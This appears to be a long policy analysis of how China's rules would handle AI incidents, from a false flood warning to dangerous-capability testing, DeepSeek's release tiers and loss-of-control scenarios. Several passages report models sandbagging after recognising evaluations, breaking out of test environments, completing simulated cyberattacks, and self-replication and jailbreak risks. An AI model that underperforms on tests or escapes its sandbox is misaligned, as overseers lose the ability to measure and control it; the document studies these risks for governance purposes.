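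Blocking an answer does not remove its cause. If the cause is a misleading page in the chatbot's search results, an engineer can exclude the page within minutes. If the model learned the error in training, the developer may have to retrain it, a remedy that Article 14 of the 2023 Interim Measures lists for unlawful content. Retraining can take days or weeks and may change answers on unrelated subjects, so the developer has to rely on a filter or an older version in the meantime.

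It is hard to prove that a rare fault has been fixed. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in 200 attempts on average. If engineers ask the question 100 times after the repair and get no dangerous answers, that proves little, because an unrepaired model would pass the same test 61 per cent of the time. About 600 safe answers in a row would reduce that chance to 5 per cent. The broad safety assessment in GB/T 45654 cannot replace this test. A careful provider would therefore test for the specific fault first, then restore the service to a small share of users before everyone else.

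In the review phase, the provider evaluates its response, runs simulations and records what it has learned. The most useful record is probably the question the model failed, in several wordings, which the provider can use to test every later version before release.

### When a user is in danger

AI providers have a binding, AI-specific duty to act in one kind of emergency, when a user of a human-like interactive service is at risk. The Interim Measures on these services, which five government bodies issued on 10 April 2026, took effect on 15 July. Article 13 requires providers to promptly identify security risks that users face and take emergency measures, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. The drafters were most worried about lonely or desperate people who confide in chatbots.

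The CAC's draft of 27 December 2025, which Huanqiu reprinted, had a three-stage procedure. If a user showed extreme emotion or dependence on the service, the provider had to intervene. If the conversation pointed to a serious danger to the user's life, health or property, the chatbot had to give prepared replies that calmed the user, encouraged them to seek help and offered professional support. If the user explicitly said they were going to commit suicide or harm themselves, a member of staff had to take over the conversation, and the provider had to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The draft required providers to collect those contact details from minors and elderly people at registration. It also made human takeovers part of the provider's safety assessment, which is possible only if someone records them.

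That draft was never binding, so a provider must take its triggers and contacts from Article 13 of the final Measures. The scope also changed from "emotional interaction" with the public in the draft to continuous emotional interaction services in the final text, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026). Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives AI companions, emotional care and virtual relationships as examples. The Measures probably don't cover a homework chatbot, even though a pupil who mentions suicide to one is in just as much danger.

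The rules also have gaps for adults. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the final Measures for identifying vulnerable users by a single criterion and propose adding their mental state. Under the draft, a provider could have had no emergency contact for a depressed 35-year-old, so a staff member who took over the conversation could have called only the police or an ambulance. Dong and Wang also want separate duties for direct and indirect providers. This matters when a companion app runs on another company's model, because the app's operator has the user's contact details while the model's developer may have the better detector.

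A duty to contact families would also produce false alarms. If a service has a million users a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000, its staff must handle 100 people each day who are quoting a song or writing a novel. A call to a parent can do harm if the parent is the cause of the distress. The Personal Information Protection Law allows a company to use personal data without consent when necessary to protect someone's life or health in an emergency. This exception applies more clearly to a real crisis than to a classifier's guess, which is a good reason to have a trained person read the conversation before anyone calls. The record should show the words that raised the alarm, who took over and when, whom they contacted, and what happened.

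This is also where Chinese and American rules are closest. Xin Yanyan's *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026) compares the Chinese draft with laws in New York and California. It finds that American law mostly leaves relationships with AI to the user and intervenes only in extremes such as suicide and self-harm, while China tries to shape the relationship itself.

### Who commands the government's response

A serious incident also starts a response by the state. Xinhua's *China introduces emergency cybersecurity plan* (2017) reported four levels of response in the National Cybersecurity Incident Emergency Plan. They correspond to the four incident grades:

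| Response level | Incident grade | Who starts the response | Who commands it |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Particularly major | Central authorities | A national headquarters set up for the incident |
| II | Major | The province or central department concerned | That province's or department's own command body |
| III | Relatively major | The locality or department where the incident occurs | The same body, under its own plan |
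| IV | General | The locality or department where the incident occurs | The same body, under its own plan |

A permanent emergency office inside the CAC coordinates between regions and ministries. At Level I, the office works around the clock, and the provinces and departments involved send it staff. At Level II, the province keeps command but can ask the office for help from other regions or from the national technical support teams. Provinces also have to build their own expert teams, as The Star's *China rolls out national cyber threat response plan* (2017) reported.

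MIIT published a parallel plan for public telecoms networks in November 2017. According to CMS's *MIIT publishes the emergency response plan for cybersecurity incidents*, an emergency office led by the CAC and MIIT coordinates the other authorities under that plan. If an AI agent brought down a mobile network, both plans could apply, and the CAC would have a leading role under each.

The technical teams are likely to be less useful for a faulty model than for a computer worm. They can analyse a worm with their own tools, but to find out why a model gives dangerous answers, they need the model's parameters, its training records and probably the engineers who built it. So even at Level I, the headquarters would depend heavily on the company whose product caused the incident.

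More fundamentally, these levels may not apply to what chatbots write, if other authorities handle content incidents under a separate plan, as they do in Cangxi county. The CAC has long removed content, so it surely has procedures for this, but an AI provider cannot prepare for them as it can for the published plan.

### Who can order a service to stop

When an incident occurs, Article 57 of the Cybersecurity Law lets the authorities require the operator to take technical and other necessary measures to remove the danger and keep it from spreading. These measures could well include taking a chatbot offline, though the article doesn't mention suspension.

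When no other law sets a penalty, the 2023 Interim Measures let the authorities warn a provider and order it to correct the problem. The authorities can also suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. This sequence is better suited to an uncooperative company than to a fast-moving emergency, although the CAC can skip the wait by treating the case as serious. Article 60 of the Cybersecurity Law allows temporary restrictions on network communications in a particular area, with the State Council's approval, if the threat to public order is grave enough. Such restrictions would also cut off hospitals and rescue teams in the area.

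Under MIIT's 2017 measures on threats to the public internet, the telecoms authorities can also have carriers and internet companies block malicious addresses and domains or stop serving them. This would help when attackers control a server or its owner doesn't respond.

The CAC removes AI products in large numbers. By June 2025, according to the Mondaq commentary, its Shanghai branch had directed 15 large platforms in a clean-up that took more than 2,700 non-compliant agents offline. That month the branch also summoned the company behind Zhumengdao, a chat app whose virtual characters had produced vulgar content. By July 2026, the first phase of a national campaign had dealt with over 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed more than 6 million pieces of unlawful information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

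These figures leave little doubt that the CAC can remove a product from the Chinese market. But they come from campaigns that lasted months, and they mostly concern content and missing filings. They don't show how fast the CAC could stop one large service that banks and hospitals had built into their own systems, or whether it would want to.

### Drills, and local plans that leave AI out

The 2017 plan requires every province and central department to hold at least one drill a year and report on it to the CAC. A province can meet this requirement without ever rehearsing an AI incident, for example by rehearsing a ransomware attack each year. TC260's guideline recommends drills for AI providers, but no authority or company in China seems to have published an account of a drill for an AI incident. Companies may well hold such drills privately.

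Local plans have the same gap. Beijing revised its guideline on information security emergency plans for government departments in 2025, when many offices were already using language models. The opening chapters of the revised standard, DB11/T 1599-2025, cover the system of plans, the drafting process and the contents of a comprehensive plan, but none of their headings mentions AI. A department that followed these chapters would therefore have to add an AI scenario on its own initiative. Cangxi's plan mentions defects in software and hardware, which could include a faulty model, but it doesn't list AI among its types of incident.

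The CAC's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, which cover the government sector and which CSET has translated, urge lower-level governments to use the same systems as their superiors. A single shared system is easier to switch off or repair, but one bad update can reach every county in a province at once. Each office therefore needs a way to work without the model, and has particular reason to rehearse it.

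A useful drill for a provider would test the steps that are new. The organiser could plant a harmful answer in a test copy of the service and time how long staff take, without the lead engineer, to find the cause, restore an older version and save the evidence. In August 2026 MIIT was among the contributors to *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI Guidelines for security incident management* (2026), draft international guidance at ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

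### The false flood warning, from alert to review

In the example of the chatbot that falsely reported a burst dam, suppose the first complaint arrives at 20:00, during the storm. The employee on duty saves the conversation and asks the chatbot the same question 100 times. It repeats the false claim in 30 of its answers, so the error is recurring. More than 10,000 users may see the claim, and it could clearly cause a panic, so the team classifies the incident as at least relatively major and starts the emergency plan.

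By 20:20 the company has blocked answers about the state of the dam. The company cannot know whether the dam is safe, so telling users that it has not burst could be just as dangerous as the original error. The chatbot should instead reply that it has no reliable information and direct people to the local emergency authorities.

Engineers then switch off web search, and the false claim disappears. The chatbot had found an article about a dam-break drill and presented the drill as a real event. The company keeps search off for the whole service, because the chatbot could make the same mistake about an earthquake or a chemical leak. It reports to the CAC at once, as the guideline recommends, without first settling whether the event meets the legal definition of a cybersecurity incident.

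None of this stops the 30,000 forwarded posts, because the company cannot delete what its users have copied to other platforms. It sends those platforms the exact text and asks them to look for it, and the CAC can order the platforms to remove it. The county government has to tell residents that the dam is intact and open the road for rescue teams, under its flood plan if it has already activated one. At this point, a quick and credible official correction probably does more good than anything the chatbot company can do.

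Over the following days, engineers change the chatbot so that it checks the date and source of disaster reports and recognises drills. They then repeat the original question. The fault used to appear in 30 of 100 answers, so 100 answers without it are good evidence of a repair. They also test other disasters, where the fault may have been rarer. The company restores search to a small group of users first. In the review, it adds the question to its test bank and works out why a customer noticed the problem before its own monitors did.

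### When the developer cannot recall the model

The response is very different if the chatbot runs on an open-weight model that thousands of people have copied. China's open-source models had passed 10 billion downloads worldwide by July 2026, according to State Council press conference figures reported in *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from a national research centre for industrial control security. Far fewer copies must be running, since one user may download a model many times and never use it, but nobody has a list of the running copies.

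| Step | Service on the developer's own servers | Copies that other people run |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | Logs, filters and complaints | Only if an operator or user tells the developer |
| Block an output | The developer adds a filter | Each operator has to add one, and can remove it |
| Roll back or retrain | Every user gets the changed model | Only those who install the new version |
| Take offline | The developer switches it off | Works for hosted services, hardly at all for private computers |
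| Save evidence | The developer has the records | The operator has them, if it kept any |
| Remove harmful posts | Platforms delete them | Platforms delete them |

The last row shows why China's system copes fairly well with a false flood warning even when the model is open. The harm spreads through public posts, which Chinese platforms can remove whichever model wrote them. The authorities can also go to the businesses that offer the model to the public in China. The Interim Measures apply to whoever provides the service, so a company that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model has to stop the unlawful content itself. Filing records should help the CAC find many of these companies.

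The developer can still replace the faulty files on download sites, publish a warning that identifies the affected versions, and supply a filter or a repaired model. If the fault counts as a security vulnerability in a network product, the developer must also report it to MIIT's platform within two days, according to Han Kun's account of the rules. MIIT could then pass the warning on, as it did for OpenClaw.

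All of these steps rely on operators who want the repair. Someone who uses a model to plan an attack will keep the old version or retrain it to remove any refusals. The attacker may never post anything that a platform could delete, and an operator abroad is beyond the reach of a CAC order. For such harm, the developer's last chance to contain the model is before publishing its parameters.

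## Whether dangerous capabilities would be found before they cause harm

A developer can hold back a dangerous model only if it discovers the danger in time. Dangerous capabilities are those that could enable mass harm, such as helping to make biological weapons or carrying out autonomous cyberattacks. Several Chinese organisations now test models for these capabilities, and in December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that ties the release of a model's parameters to how capable the model is. But the tests and the policy are voluntary. The compulsory check before launch, filing with the CAC, mainly covers content, and no Chinese rule clearly requires a developer to tell the state that its model has become dangerous.

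### What early detection requires

A model can answer every question about politics and health acceptably and still be able to break into well-protected networks, so evaluators have to test for that ability specifically. Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of test. Evaluators can ask questions that measure dangerous knowledge, give the model multi-step tasks to carry out as an agent, or run an "uplift" study, which compares people who have the model's help with people who have only other tools.

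The developer or the regulator also needs a threshold, and should set it before seeing any results. In a hypothetical uplift study, 5 out of 100 novices using a search engine complete a step towards making a pathogen, compared with 20 out of 100 using the model. Someone has to judge whether 15 extra successes are too many, and a company that does so a week before a launch will be tempted to find the number acceptable.

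The state then has to learn of the result, because it can warn possible targets, such as banks and power companies, and ask whether rival models have the same ability, which a single developer can hardly do. Finally, crossing the threshold must have a consequence, such as tighter security for the model's parameters, restricted access or no release.

China meets these requirements only in part:

| Requirement | Binding rules | Voluntary practice |
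|---|---|---|
| Tests for specific capabilities before release | None; the assessment for filing is mainly about content | Research bodies and some developers run them, often after release |
| Thresholds fixed in advance | None for dangerous capabilities | Shanghai AI Laboratory's "yellow lines" and "red lines"; DeepSeek's three levels |
| A duty to tell the state | Covers incidents and security flaws; unclear for a model's abilities | Companies decide |
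| A consequence | The CAC can hold up a public service at filing, but has no capability standard to apply | DeepSeek's conditions for publishing parameters |

### How the official list of risks grew

TC260 has described dangerous capabilities in more detail as it has revised its AI Safety Governance Framework. It released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, according to SESEC's English edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The risks listed in DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) include the misuse of "dual-use items and technologies", which have both civilian and military uses, and AI becoming uncontrollable in the future. These entries are brief, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* credited version 1.0 with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks", meaning risks from the most capable models.

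Version 2.0, published in September 2025, was much more specific about weapons. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, by Sheehan and Singer (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment, reports that TC260 warned that people could lose control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Extremists might obtain this knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it composes an answer. The paper calls this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that models absorb dual-use knowledge in training.

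One of TC260's remedies was to exclude sensitive material on these weapons from the training data. That should help, but it does little to keep a model from finding such material later, and a capable model may work out some of the missing steps from ordinary biology or chemistry. Developers that exclude this material therefore still need to test the finished model.

TC260 also warned in version 2.0 that open-weight models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models." Sheehan and Singer found the countermeasure unsatisfying, because TC260 asked only for better assessment of how security flaws spread from a base model to the products built on it. A criminal who retrains a model is using abilities that the developer meant it to have, not an inherited security flaw.

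TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, as reported in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Cyberattacks are now prominent in the framework, which describes attackers who give orders in ordinary language and let AI conduct a complex attack, or who build and spread autonomous cyberweapons. TC260 warns that defences relying on fixed rules and known samples could all fail. It adds that in research and testing, advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks and have broken through the limits of their test environments.

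In the preface, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress, through models that learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. The committee asks whether the speed and direction of this progress could go beyond what people can foresee and control, and calls for vigilance.

Self-improvement is particularly hard to detect with a pre-launch check because it would happen inside a laboratory, perhaps long before there was a service to file. Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist of the Beijing safety company Fangcun AI, said in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that supervision may have to extend to the development process if AI takes a larger part in developing the next generation of AI.

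Weapons also remain a concern. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a South Korean commentary, version 3.0 covers all the catastrophic risks that preoccupy American policymakers and many others that don't, such as threats to ideological security. A September 2026 headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had flagged risks from combining AI and biology.

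A lack of official awareness is therefore no longer the main problem. But in its opening principles, TC260 calls only for active study of common norms for catastrophic AI risks, which does not give developers a test to run or a score to stay below.

### The five risk levels

TC260 introduced a method for grading risks in version 2.0 and kept it in 3.0. The grade depends on the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. OhmyNews reports that version 3.0 has five levels, with more detailed rules for each industry. Under principle 1.2, whoever grades a risk then chooses measures to match.

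The Framework is not binding, so what a level requires of a company depends on industry rules. Sheehan and Singer found the method rather high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". TC260 introduced it in 2025 and asked each industry's regulators to adopt and adapt it. For example, a hospital regulator could require a doctor's approval for every decision by a high-risk system, while a transport regulator could require an emergency stop. Until a regulator writes such a rule, a company may lawfully sell even a system at the highest level if it meets its other legal duties.

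The three dimensions work well for grading the risk of accidents in ordinary use, but less well for misuse. A model that sets drug doses in 500 hospitals can do more harm than one that suggests recipes to 500 families, and grading by application scenario reflects this. But a single malicious user could cause a disaster with a model that can design a pathogen, so the scale of its use is a poor measure of the danger. An unreleased model has no users and no application scenario, so it can be graded only on its level of intelligence. A regulator would have to let that dimension outweigh the other two.

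TC260 is turning the grading method into a standard, but again for applications. It invited organisations to help draft the standard ten days after releasing version 2.0, and issued a draft for comment on 15 July 2026 (Mok, 2026, *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications*). Such a standard should help a bank decide how carefully to supervise its chatbot, but it isn't well suited to deciding whether a new model is too dangerous to publish.

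Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described version 3.0 of the Framework as setting out recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 to the voluntary AI risk framework of the American standards institute NIST, but expect China to turn its own into binding standards much faster. Standards for labelling AI-generated content set a precedent by taking effect within about a year of version 1.0. But labelling serves the Party's long-standing interest in controlling information, and standards for testing AI models for biological weapons risks may take longer.

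### Who tests Chinese models

In July 2026, MIIT began work on a safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Richard Chen, 2026) reports that the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which MIIT leads, invited companies and experts to help build it. The centre argued that existing frameworks could not meet the complex needs of safety governance.

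The planned tests will assess content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. They will cover 31 risks in five categories. GB/T 45654-2025, the standard that companies use for filing, also has 31 risks in five categories, so MIIT's centre probably plans to test the same list. The centre plans to combine human oversight with stress tests and "fuzzing", which means feeding a system large numbers of unusual inputs. It wants to measure false statements, data leaks and "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

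Jailbreak tests are relevant to dangerous capabilities because they measure how easily a user can get past a refusal, but they don't measure what the user gains by doing so. A weak model may be harmless even if it is easy to jailbreak, while a very capable model that resists 99 attempts in 100 may still help a patient attacker. None of the six dimensions measures skill at cyberattack or weapons design. The centre could add tests of these skills while it builds the benchmark, but it has not announced any thresholds, results or requirement to use the benchmark.

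CAICT, the government-affiliated research academy, has come closer. In a November 2025 report, it tested 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series and rated two of them high risk, according to Zhang and colleagues. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could produce complete attack code. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* gave a harsher summary of what appear to be the same tests, reporting that most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. The two accounts are compatible if CAICT rated only the worst cases "high risk".

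The most complete Chinese design for catching dangerous capabilities early is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, published with Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework sets two kinds of threshold. A "yellow line" is an early warning, and a developer whose model approaches one should add protection and oversight before continuing. A "red line" marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead the developer to restrict further development or release. The thresholds cover dangers including cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control.

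The laboratory wants developers to predict a model's abilities before training, test it before deployment and keep monitoring it afterwards. The predictions would come from "scaling laws", the statistical relationship between a model's performance and the resources that go into it. A model crosses one biological red line if it makes harmful agents easier to acquire and spread. The tests the laboratory recommends for this include the existing benchmarks WMDP-Bio, which covers hazardous biological knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which covers biology research skills.

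These benchmarks are cheap and repeatable, but they fall well short of testing whether a model has crossed the red line. A high score shows that the model knows a good deal of biology, not that a novice could use it to grow a pathogen without making a fatal mistake in the laboratory. An uplift study could test this more directly, but it would cost far more and have its own safety problems. Benchmarks are therefore better suited to a yellow line than a red one.

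Shanghai AI Laboratory also published a technical report on its own risk tests that July. According to a commentary in AI Frontiers, which Zhang and colleagues quote, the tests showed "closer convergence" with American and British ones and used some of the same methods. The overlap should make Chinese results easier for foreign experts to interpret. But developers don't have to run the tests, and the laboratory cannot stop a launch.

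Concordia AI tracks models on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which covered 47 frontier models by July 2026. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform on 19 July, and in August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

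If the increase is real, a state warning system should pick it up. But it coincided with a new version of the platform, so some of it may reflect changes in the tests, such as better detection. A regulator could settle the question by running the old and new tests on the same models. No rule requires the CAC to investigate, or even to reply to Concordia AI.

Independent tests often come too late to affect a launch. Fangcun AI ran 34 tests of how DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 behaves as an agent, as reported in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. DeepSeek released the model on 17 October 2026, and Fangcun finished testing on 25 October. By then the model had spent a week as the most-used model on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models. Fangcun tested the model through the same public interface as any customer.

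Fangcun also warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. TC260 reports in Framework 3.0 that some models have deliberately performed worse after noticing an evaluation. This makes low scores less reliable. A model that breaks into a simulated network clearly has the ability to do so, but one that fails may have lacked the skill, been prompted poorly or held back.

Developers can avoid the delay by testing their own models, and some do. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack, but did not publish the results. A Concordia AI survey that Zhang and colleagues cite found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. It is unclear how thoroughly the other ten tested their models, if they did at all.

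### What has to happen after an alarming result

Under the existing rules on incidents and security flaws, a Chinese developer has no clear legal duty to report a dangerous capability it finds in its own tests. AI Safety in China noted that TC260's advisory emergency guideline does not explicitly address frontier risks.

Seventeen companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, instead signed AI Safety Commitments in December 2024, pledging to assess models before release and test them throughout their life cycle. Five more companies signed a revised version in July 2025, which added a pledge to assess misuse "in frontier fields" more closely. A company that finds a serious danger in testing can keep these pledges by fixing it as it thinks best, without telling the regulator.

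Foreign rules are stronger than China's on some points. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they test for dangerous capabilities and what precautions they will take at each threshold. They must also report, within 24 hours, any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models is the most useful for early warning. Developers that follow it define at least one risk tier that current models have not reached and estimate when their models might reach it, which gives the authorities time to prepare.

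### The case for frontier safety policies

Zhang and colleagues propose to fill the gap with "frontier safety policies", in which a developer commits in advance to tests, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and measures it will take at each threshold. They first made the proposal in a November 2025 preprint, *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, and presented a revised version at a conference in June 2026.

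The researchers start from the four phases of Chinese emergency management. A safety policy belongs to the first, prevention and preparation, because the company decides on its precautions without time pressure. Regular tests belong to the second, monitoring and warning, and the researchers compare them to the China Earthquake Administration's network of sensors. A warning loses most of its value once an earthquake or a dangerous model has done visible damage. The researchers don't claim that the policies would help much with the two later phases, response and recovery.

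The comparison with earthquakes is helpful, but it makes capability tests look somewhat more reliable than they are. A seismic sensor records an earthquake that has already begun, whereas a capability test is meant to predict what people might do with a model. The model may also recognise the test and behave differently, while a sensor doesn't change how the ground moves.

Zhang and colleagues want to make the policies compulsory through the existing filing process. Under GB/T 45654, a provider already prepares documents about its training data and monitoring, then assesses its model against the 31 risks. They would add to the documents a safety policy that sets several thresholds above the current model's abilities and the extra measures for each. They would also add tests for catastrophic risk, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory's, to the assessment. The regulator could set the thresholds itself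 or leave them to the developers, as California does.

The researchers point to a February 2024 document, an earlier version of the requirements in GB/T 45654, in which TC260 told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including self-replication, malware and biological or chemical weapons. They see this as a foundation to build on. It could also be a sign of reluctance, since the final standard came more than a year later and still set no test for these dangers. Perhaps the tests weren't ready, or the drafters didn't want to burden companies that were trying to catch up with American rivals. The lack of tests is getting easier to fix, but the concern about burdening companies may not be.

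Experience abroad gives some reason to doubt voluntary policies. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. By December 2025 eight had not done so, including Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, the three Chinese signatories that Zhang and colleagues name. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had written the first such policy, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited a collective action problem, in which a company that stops alone may lose ground to less careful rivals. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a reason to put the policies into law. That seems right, because a rule for every developer removes part of the disadvantage of being cautious, though it doesn't remove competition from abroad.

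Companies would still run most of the tests themselves under such a law, and a company that must delay a launch if its model fails has a reason to test lightly. The researchers acknowledge this and the risk that government tests become rigid. A reasonable compromise would be for the developer to run all the tests and an outside laboratory to repeat a sample that the developer cannot choose.

Open release is harder to deal with because many of the precautions in American policies, such as filtering answers and restricting access, work only on the developer's own servers. TC260 acknowledges in Framework 3.0 that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so the developer needs to test what the model can do without them before releasing it.

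Even so, open release has some advantages for safety. Li Xiaojian, Fangcun's chief executive, argued in his Global Times interview that outsiders can examine open-weight models more thoroughly than closed ones. Defenders can also use them. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, used Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, after more restricted American models proved less useful. These are good reasons not to ban open release altogether, but they don't help much with a model that makes biological weapons easier to build, because defenders can't fix the human body's weaknesses with a software patch.

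### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek published an AI risk policy in December 2026, which weakens the objection that Chinese developers don't write such documents. According to Clubic's *Craintes sur l'IA*, the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. The levels below come from ITHome's summary, *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*.

| Level | How capable the model is | What DeepSeek may do |
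|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model on comparable benchmarks | Offer it as a service and publish the parameters |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Release it after a red-line analysis, strict safeguards and explicit approval; before publishing the parameters, also test it without safeguards and consider a staged release |
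| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Carry out a red-line analysis; publish the parameters only after showing and recording internally that the remaining risk is well short of the red lines |

This is a real if-then policy, and testing without safeguards is right for an open-weight model. Clubic reports that the top level halts deployment, but according to ITHome's summary, it bans publishing the parameters. DeepSeek could presumably still offer an L3 model from its own servers, where it can filter answers and switch the model off.

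However, the thresholds depend on how other models score. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a test of hacking skill and the best model in the world scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 70 would be at L2. If a competitor then releases an open-weight model that scores 75, the DeepSeek model drops to L1 and no longer needs a red-line analysis, even though its hacking skill has not changed.

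There is a sensible argument for this, since a weaker tool adds little danger if attackers can already download a better one. But if several companies reason this way, each release raises the baseline for the next. As long as closed American models stay ahead, the hacking skill available to everyone could rise a long way without any open-weight developer reaching its own top level. A fixed threshold would prevent this, so applying the red-line analysis at every level would be safer.

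DeepSeek also enforces the policy itself. ITHome's summary mentions internal approval and records but no notice to the authorities, so an L3 result might not reach the CAC. Other developers have taken smaller steps. In autumn 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter reported on a staged release of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 and on limits to cyberattack in Moonshot's Kimi.

### Whether filing is already the gate

One argument that China needs no new system of safety policies is that the state can already stop a dangerous model and would do so if necessary. Developers must file an assessment with the CAC before a public launch, and the CAC can decline to accept it. California's law, by comparison, mainly requires developers to disclose what they do. China also relies on standards, security assessments and outside testing. The Standard notes that it has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies,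 a measure Anthropic has advocated.

Officials can refuse a model because of a dangerous capability only if they know about it, and the content tests won't reveal it. The CAC could ask for more than those tests, and surely would in a case that worried the leadership. But somebody would already have to be suspicious, whereas a routine test is meant to find dangerous capabilities without prior suspicion.

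Filing also misses models that a developer keeps for internal use. It may not cover a company that only posts parameters for others to download, since this may not count as providing a service. Chinese policy has generally favoured open release. A study in *Science* with co-authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba, cited by Zhang and colleagues, describes open-source exemptions as a feature of China's rules. China introduced new AI export controls in 2026, but Concordia AI judged in its newsletter in October that they were "not the end of open weight".

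Filing and safety policies therefore complement each other more than the debate suggests. Safety policies address dangerous capabilities but lack the legal force of filing, which doesn't cover those capabilities. If the CAC made capability tests a condition of filing, it would cover the large public chatbots through an existing office and procedure. It would still need separate rules for parameters that a developer publishes without a service and for models that stay inside the laboratory. Those cases matter most for open release and self-improvement, so adding tests to filing, the easiest reform, would leave some of the worst risks uncovered.

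### Chen Yixin's call for a risk control system

State security minister Chen Yixin proposed an AI supervision platform in an article published in the magazine *中国网信* on 13 September 2026. He also used the article to call on China to speed up work on a broader system to prevent and control AI safety risks, the Singapore newspaper Zaobao reported. He wanted officials to study how AI is developing, assess the potential dangers of new technology and close loopholes in time.

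According to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, China's minister of state security gave two American examples when he wrote about cyberattacks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. He called them landmarks of a new stage in which finding software flaws becomes an industrial process and AI systems fight each other. He warned that cheaper and easier attacks seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure.

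A security minister has good reason to worry about foreign models, but monitoring them is different from testing models before release. China cannot order Anthropic to file a model with the CAC or postpone a launch. It can follow what American companies publish, estimate what their models could do to Chinese networks, and repair those networks first. MIIT's vulnerability platform and CNCERT/CC's alerts are probably more useful for this than a new benchmark.

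Chinese models need a different kind of monitoring, because the state has power over their developers. These models also pose risks. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, researchers told Reuters in a report carried by The Standard. Chen's supervision platform could collect capability results from Chinese developers before they publish their models' parameters. He has not said that it would, and his description would also fit a platform that mainly watched for hostile propaganda and foreign hackers.

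## Whether a loss-of-control event would be detected and handled

An AI system is out of control when it acts outside the limits its operators have set and they cannot readily stop or correct it. This can happen without a malicious user. In 2024 Chinese officials described loss of control as a distant future in which AI competes with humanity for power. By 2026 they were also describing it as a fault in AI agents already in use. China's incident rules would work fairly quickly if an agent seriously damaged a Chinese company's network and somebody recognised what had happened, but they barely cover an agent that escapes its operators' control inside a laboratory and does no damage.

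### From a takeover to a misbehaving agent

In version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, and so competes with humans for control. In version 2.0, a year later, TC260 added a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence as the first step in this scenario, according to Channel NewsAsia's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Version 2.0 also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website explained that the principle guards against threats to human survival and development, and mentioned the possibility of AI "breaking loose".

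Officials cannot monitor much of this scenario, because there is no accepted test for self-awareness or a desire for power. Self-copying and the pursuit of resources are more practical signs to monitor, because a model needs accounts, storage and network connections for either, and all of these leave traces.

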